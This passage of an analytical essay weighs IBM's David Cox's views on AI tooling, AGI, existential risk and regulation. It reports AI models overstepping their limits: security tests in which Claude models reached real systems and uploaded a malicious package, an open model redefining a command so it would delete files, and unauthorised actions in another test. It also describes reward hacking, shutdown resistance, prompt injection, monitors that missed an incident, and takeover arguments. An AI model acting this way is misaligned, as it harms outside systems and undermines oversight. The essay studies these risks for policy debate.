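The check can be a second LLM that acts as a judge, or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one job. Cox says the person calling the function doesn't need to know which. Ordinary code can handle the simplest requirements, such as a limit of 100 words. IBM Research's *IBM at ICML 2026* (2026) describes a spoken version that IBM demonstrated at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. The assistant, which ran on a single laptop, generated several answers at once, scored each against requirements written in plain English, and spoke the first that met them all. A screen showed the failures in red.

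Fulton's reason is that a system that fails one time in ten is useless if nobody knows which time it failed. If 10 answers in 100 contain an unsupported claim and the check catches nine of them, users see about one bad answer instead of ten. But this works only if the check is good. A model that checks its own answers may repeat the mistake it made in writing them, and a requirement such as "the email should be engaging" is much harder to check than a word count.

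IBM reports favourable results but gives little detail. *Generative Computing and the Future of AI Software Development*, ICML's abstract of a talk on IBM's approach, claims that small components can match or beat prompting at detecting hallucinations and checking constraints, at lower cost. Fulton and Strobelt, in *Introduction to Generative Computing*, claim that adapters match the accuracy of models fine-tuned for the same task, with less cost and delay. Neither source quantifies the gain or shows that a small model with checks does as well as a large model without them, which is the comparison a buyer would want most.

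There is better evidence that developers have the problem Mellea is meant to solve. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who work on agents and conducted 20 case studies, in a study IBM Research lists in its conference programme. They found that 68 percent of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that reliability was the developers' main difficulty. Yet 70 percent relied on prompting off-the-shelf models, the practice Cox wants to replace.

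### Loops, branches and long tasks

*Back to Basics* goes further than Cox does in his interviews. It calls control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps, an "Achilles' heel" of LLMs. It says even the largest models get lost in complicated instructions and cannot go through a list a fixed number of times without help, although students learn such loops and branches in their first week of computer science.

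This description of what agents can do is now out of date. An agent that turns a security fix into a working attack has to form a plan, test it, respond to errors and try again. UK AISI now tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. According to Globaia, a site that compiles AI statistics, the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles every four months. At that rate, it would have grown eightfold in the year after the post.

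Part of the claim still holds because of the words "without help". An agent asked to process 500 files can write and run a short program with a loop, so conventional software does the counting. This fits IBM's view that LLMs and code should share the work. The remaining disagreement is about whether the developer or the model decides the order of the steps. In Mellea the developer decides, and Fulton and Strobelt criticise agent frameworks for handing control to the model because the result is hard to debug. The long tasks of 2026 show that handing over control often works, but not that it works reliably enough for a payroll system.

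Another complaint in the post has held up better. An LLM receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in a document and the model may follow it. Making the model more capable doesn't remove this weakness, and an agent with access to more tools can do more harm when it follows such a command.

### What Cox expects from automation

Cox is impatient with hype, but in a 2025 interview he was more enthusiastic about AI than his interviewer, Krietzberg. Krietzberg pictured technology as a pyramid with electricity at the bottom and AI as a cherry on top, which people could remove without much trouble. Cox disagreed, saying that AI would be transformative and that it was too early to know how powerful it would become. He thought society would soon assume that every person could do ten times what they can do today, just as his teams in India, Brazil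 and Ireland already depend on instant communication. He gave no date and didn't say how to measure the increase, so the 'ten times' figure is better read as an indication of scale than as a forecast.

Cox gave more concrete examples in 2023. He said a designer using conventional software could manage mechanical linkages of five or six bars, while an AI system from his lab could design them with twenty. He also predicted that AI would be "game changing" for programming, because people could describe what they wanted and get working code. That prediction has held up well. In IBM's *Kush Varshney wants you to rethink computing again*, Varshney, an IBM researcher, recalls a colleague who used Anthropic's Claude Code to build an interactive demonstration of a quantum-inspired sign language in an hour or two.

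In the same 2023 interview, Cox praised conversation as a way to control computers because users would no longer have to learn menus and buttons. This is compatible with his later complaint about prompts if users talk to a system that engineers build from tested parts. But the roles of user and engineer are harder to separate when someone asks an agent for a program, because that person is building software by talking to a system.

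Cox was optimistic about jobs. He called displacement a "legitimate concern" but pointed to agriculture, which once employed over 90 percent of Americans and now employs few, without mass unemployment. He argued that people's appetite for more goods and services is nearly insatiable. The comparison is reassuring about the long run, but it barely addresses workers who lose their jobs in the meantime. It also assumes that people will still do the new work better than machines. Cox's picture of the world in twenty years, which he borrowed from the MIT economist David Autor, makes that assumption somewhat less secure, because in it intellectual work becomes abundant, like a natural resource.

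Cox expects people to become dependent on AI and doesn't think this is unusual. He told Krietzberg that few people today can light a fire without modern equipment, and that the planet could not support its present population without modern farming and communications. He expects AI to act mostly as a "thought partner" that checks people's work. But someone who has stopped doing a task unaided will find it harder to notice when a fluent answer is wrong, and Cox thinks people are already bad at noticing this.

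## Artificial general intelligence, existential risk and regulation

Cox expects AI to transform work, but he doesn't think this requires AGI, and he regards the pursuit of AGI as a distraction. He made his fullest case in the 2025 interview with Krietzberg. The conversation wandered, but the argument can be put in order:

1. Nobody has defined AGI.
2. The useful work people want from AI does not require an independent entity with its own goals.
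3. Users who imagine a superintelligence behind the screen become less careful about its mistakes.
4. The developers of a tool can specify what it must do and which errors are tolerable. Nobody can write a specification for a "digital God".
5. Talk of extinction diverts attention from ordinary problems and can lead to regulatory capture, the shaping of rules so that they serve the firms they are meant to restrain.
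6. Governments should therefore regulate uses of AI, such as decisions about health care, and not models above a certain size.

Most of this concerns what engineers should build. To draw a conclusion about law from it, Cox must also assume that the harms worth regulating occur when someone uses a finished model. He doesn't state this assumption, and events in 2026 have made it harder to defend.

### Why anyone would want AGI

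Cox was blunter about AGI in January 2026, telling The Neuron, "It doesn't serve any purpose I can identify." He noticed "almost a weird cult-like vibe" around people who seemed to be ushering in humanity's successor, and he wanted humanity to remain at the centre. He responded to the idea that AGI would be like having 200 people with doctorates at one's service by saying that he already had 200 working for him, which "causes more problems than it solves".

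The joke has a serious side, since someone has to direct all those experts and check their work. But IBM still employs them, presumably because they are worth the trouble. Cox also said only that we don't need AGI "for most things", which leaves open that some might need it. He told Krietzberg he had no problem with "a very, very flexible intelligence" as long as its makers had a clear idea of what it was for. He seems to object more to a system that decides for itself what to do than to one that can do many things.

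He is right that AGI lacks an agreed definition, but people can warn about AI without using the term. For example, one can ask whether AI systems will soon carry out AI research without human help, and what would follow if they did.

A larger difficulty is that other companies can build the kind of AI Cox doesn't want. He predicted that the field would divide, with some developers pursuing AGI and others treating AI as a new kind of software, and expected much of the progress to come from the software approach. Even if he is right, IBM's decision to build tools does not protect anyone from a dangerous system that another company builds.

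### Tools and specifications

The Neuron summed up IBM's approach as treating models as "tools rather than entities". For Cox, the practical advantage of a tool is that its developers know when it is good enough. For example, a hospital could decide how often a program that reads X-rays may miss a fracture, test it on cases with known answers, and reject it if it does worse. Cox asked of a digital God, "What is the spec on that one?" He said that thinking of models as tools also lets people say that it is too early for some uses.

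This is good engineering advice, but the specification describes the task, not the LLM that performs it. Cox admits that LLMs are hard to specify. He told IBM Research in 2026 that models can be "frustratingly unpredictable" in a way that regular software is not. In the 2025 interview he said that researchers could fill encyclopedias with what they don't know about AI systems, and that "just because we build it doesn't mean we understand how it works". People who warn of existential risk also start from the fact that these models are unpredictable and poorly understood. Cox responds by putting checks around the model, but they worry that a sufficiently capable model would get past those checks.

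The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) agrees with Cox that AI models are tools without goals of their own, but still treats alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its developers actually want, as serious and unsolved. In one of its examples, developers trained a program to collect points in a computer race, and it learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing. A far more capable system with a badly chosen target might also resist interruption, because it could not complete its task after someone had switched it off. This argument doesn't depend on whether the goal is the system's own, so it applies even if one accepts Cox's distinction between tools and entities.

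Cox's point about careless users is partly right, since people do overestimate the intelligence behind fluent text. But it applies to people who admire a supposed superintelligence. Someone who fears that a system might deceive them is more likely to check its work.

IBM recommends similar suspicion. The Neuron's newsletter describes the company's safety philosophy as "Treat AI agents as insider threats" but doesn't elaborate. In computer security, an insider threat is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems who may misuse it, through malice or carelessness. The usual precautions are to give people only the access their jobs require, record what they do, and have someone else approve dangerous actions. In the same episode, Cox described an open model, not one of IBM's, that tried to redefine the command for listing files so that it would delete them. An agent without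 permission to delete files could not have done much damage that way.

The advice is sensible, but it fits oddly with describing AI as a tool, since people don't usually guard against disloyalty in their tools. Cox could reply that the precautions make sense for any unpredictable software and don't imply that it has a will of its own. That's fair, but it also means that software can require the same precautions as a disloyal employee.

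### Harm before deployment

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

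These were tests of the kind Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, and no customer was involved, so a rule about AI in health care or lending would not have applied. A government could count security testing as a use and require testers to verify that their environments are isolated. That would broaden Cox's principle but still be consistent with it. However, the regulator would have to assess the models as well as their uses to know which models are capable enough to make such tests dangerous.

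Cox could fairly reply that these were badly contained tools. McKerchar took this view for the security firm Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He had called a similar OpenAI incident more of a containment story than an attacker story, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It found that the models kept to their assigned exercises throughout, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. None of the task descriptions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, so Cox could reasonably say that a better specification would have helped.

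But poor containment only partly explains the incidents. In July, Anthropic had described them as closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. In the repository case, clearer signs that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise, the model from the repository case, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30 percent. The containment was the same, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic cautions that results from a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

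In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that misconfiguration also can't explain. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

Treating agents as insider threats would have helped, depending on how they were monitored. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which examine the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the repository incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A company that suspects an employee wouldn't rely on the employee's own account, and it shouldn't rely on an agent's either.

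Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a fuller version of the tool view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The Neuron noted its resemblance to Cox's philosophy, since both treat AI as transformative, like electricity or the internet, but shaped and directed by people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends largely on the system around a model, including monitoring, fail-safes and limits on access. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in important work, because people will trust a system with high-stakes tasks only after it has proved reliable on low-stakes ones.

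This gives a reason, missing from Cox's interviews, to expect that the danger of a system would become apparent before it could do great harm. The 2026 incidents partly support that expectation. The failures came early, did limited damage and led Anthropic to tighten its testing. However, the models reached outside systems that nobody had decided to trust them with, and caution by hospitals and banks is little protection against that kind of unintended access.

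### Distraction and motive

Krietzberg suggested to Cox that talk of a future superintelligence conveniently draws attention away from biased decisions, pollution and misinformation. Cox declined to comment on anyone's motives but found it "suspicious at some level" to tell people to ignore present problems in favour of "science fiction". He worried that if companies persuaded governments that only a few could be trusted with such a dangerous technology, the resulting rules would protect those few. The view he was criticising felt fringe to him, but he acknowledged that it was "somewhat mainstream" in AI.

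Attention is limited, and in a July 2025 commentary Brookings likewise advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks. But that advice partly assumed there was plenty of time. Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at even a human technician's level. By September 2026, OpenAI was predicting that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. The two kinds of concern also overlap more than Cox allows, since a model that breaks into a real company's systems does harm now and provides evidence about loss of control.

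As warnings about AI have become mainstream, so has suspicion about the motives behind them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the reaction in September 2026 when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and many people took the statement as either a blunder or "fear marketing". A company might well benefit from seeming to own something so powerful, but that doesn't show whether 10 percent is too high. The marketing explanation also fits poorly with Hubinger's support for a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives.

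A speaker's interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence. This applies to Cox too, because IBM would benefit from rules that do not restrict model developers.

### The warnings Cox has not answered

Cox gave Krietzberg no probability of catastrophe, and none appears in The Neuron's published excerpts, the 2026 interview with IBM Research or the essay in The Batch. Those sources also don't show whether he signed either of the two well-known open letters of 2023, one calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the other for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. His remarks about *Terminator* make it unlikely that he supported the letters, but they are not evidence that he declined to sign. He also doesn't address any particular argument for how people might lose control of AI.

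Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, made such an argument when he joined the board of its nonprofit parent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argues that once AI systems can do all AI research, each improvement provides more and better researchers to make the next one. He thinks this might produce more algorithmic progress in six months than occurred in the previous nine years or so, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so an agent might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it had done if doing so raised its score. Christiano expects that if developers built superintelligence without much better alignment, people would permanently lose control of it, and most could die.

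Christiano put the risk at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three, and described the figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. Two months later he was more worried. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which is less precise than the headline's figure. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and called on developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. A cynic could still see regulatory capture in a pause that kept today's leading developers ahead, but asking OpenAI to pause would be a strange way to serve its interests.

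Christiano's argument depends on companies training useful agents to get high scores and using them to speed up their own research. A company might do both while thinking of AI as a tool, without wanting to build a digital God. Cox could dispute how quickly the research would accelerate, or argue that monitoring would catch misbehaving agents in time. The test incidents give him some support, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. The agents pursued those tasks recklessly, but that is very different from planning to take power.

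Nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. That should make people wary of Christiano's percentages, and equally of Cox's confidence that the danger exists only in films.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the outside evaluation group METR, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they considered the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review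 was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it.

METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risks from automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the catastrophic risk low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cox can cite both reviews against anyone who says catastrophe is imminent, but they are less helpful to his view of regulation. If the risk is low because capability is limited, someone has to track capability, and rules about health care or lending don't do that.

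### Regulating uses or models

Cox says "we should regulate the use, not the technology intrinsically". This works well for many harms. A wrong medical decision hurts a patient just as much when it comes from a small model, and health regulators already know what a safe treatment requires. Cox's claim about capability density also supports an argument against size limits, though he did not make that argument to Krietzberg. If a model can soon match one ten times larger, a fixed limit will miss systems as capable as those it was meant to cover. Size limits work better for new abilities, which usually appear first in the most expensive models.

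Cox complained about rules that would "restrict what you can do with AI" above a certain size. The American state laws that single out large developers are milder, because they govern what a developer must disclose and don't restrict what its customers may do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

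The thresholds also do not obviously favour the largest companies. SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. The largest Granite 4.1 model, with 30 billion weights and about 15 trillion training tokens, would therefore have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the European threshold and less than a thirtieth of the Californian one. The extra duties fall on companies that build much larger models than IBM does. Cox's fear of regulatory capture would apply better to a licensing system in which only rich companies could afford a licence. Rules about use can also benefit model developers by leaving hospitals and banks responsible for what they buy.

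The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. It places strict requirements on high-risk uses, including many in medicine, much as Cox recommends. It also requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether an accidental internet connection would count as real-world testing.

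SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Claude incidents involved real companies' data, but Anthropic reported no injuries and found no concealment. Although California's law targets the models themselves, it probably would not have required Anthropic to report these incidents.
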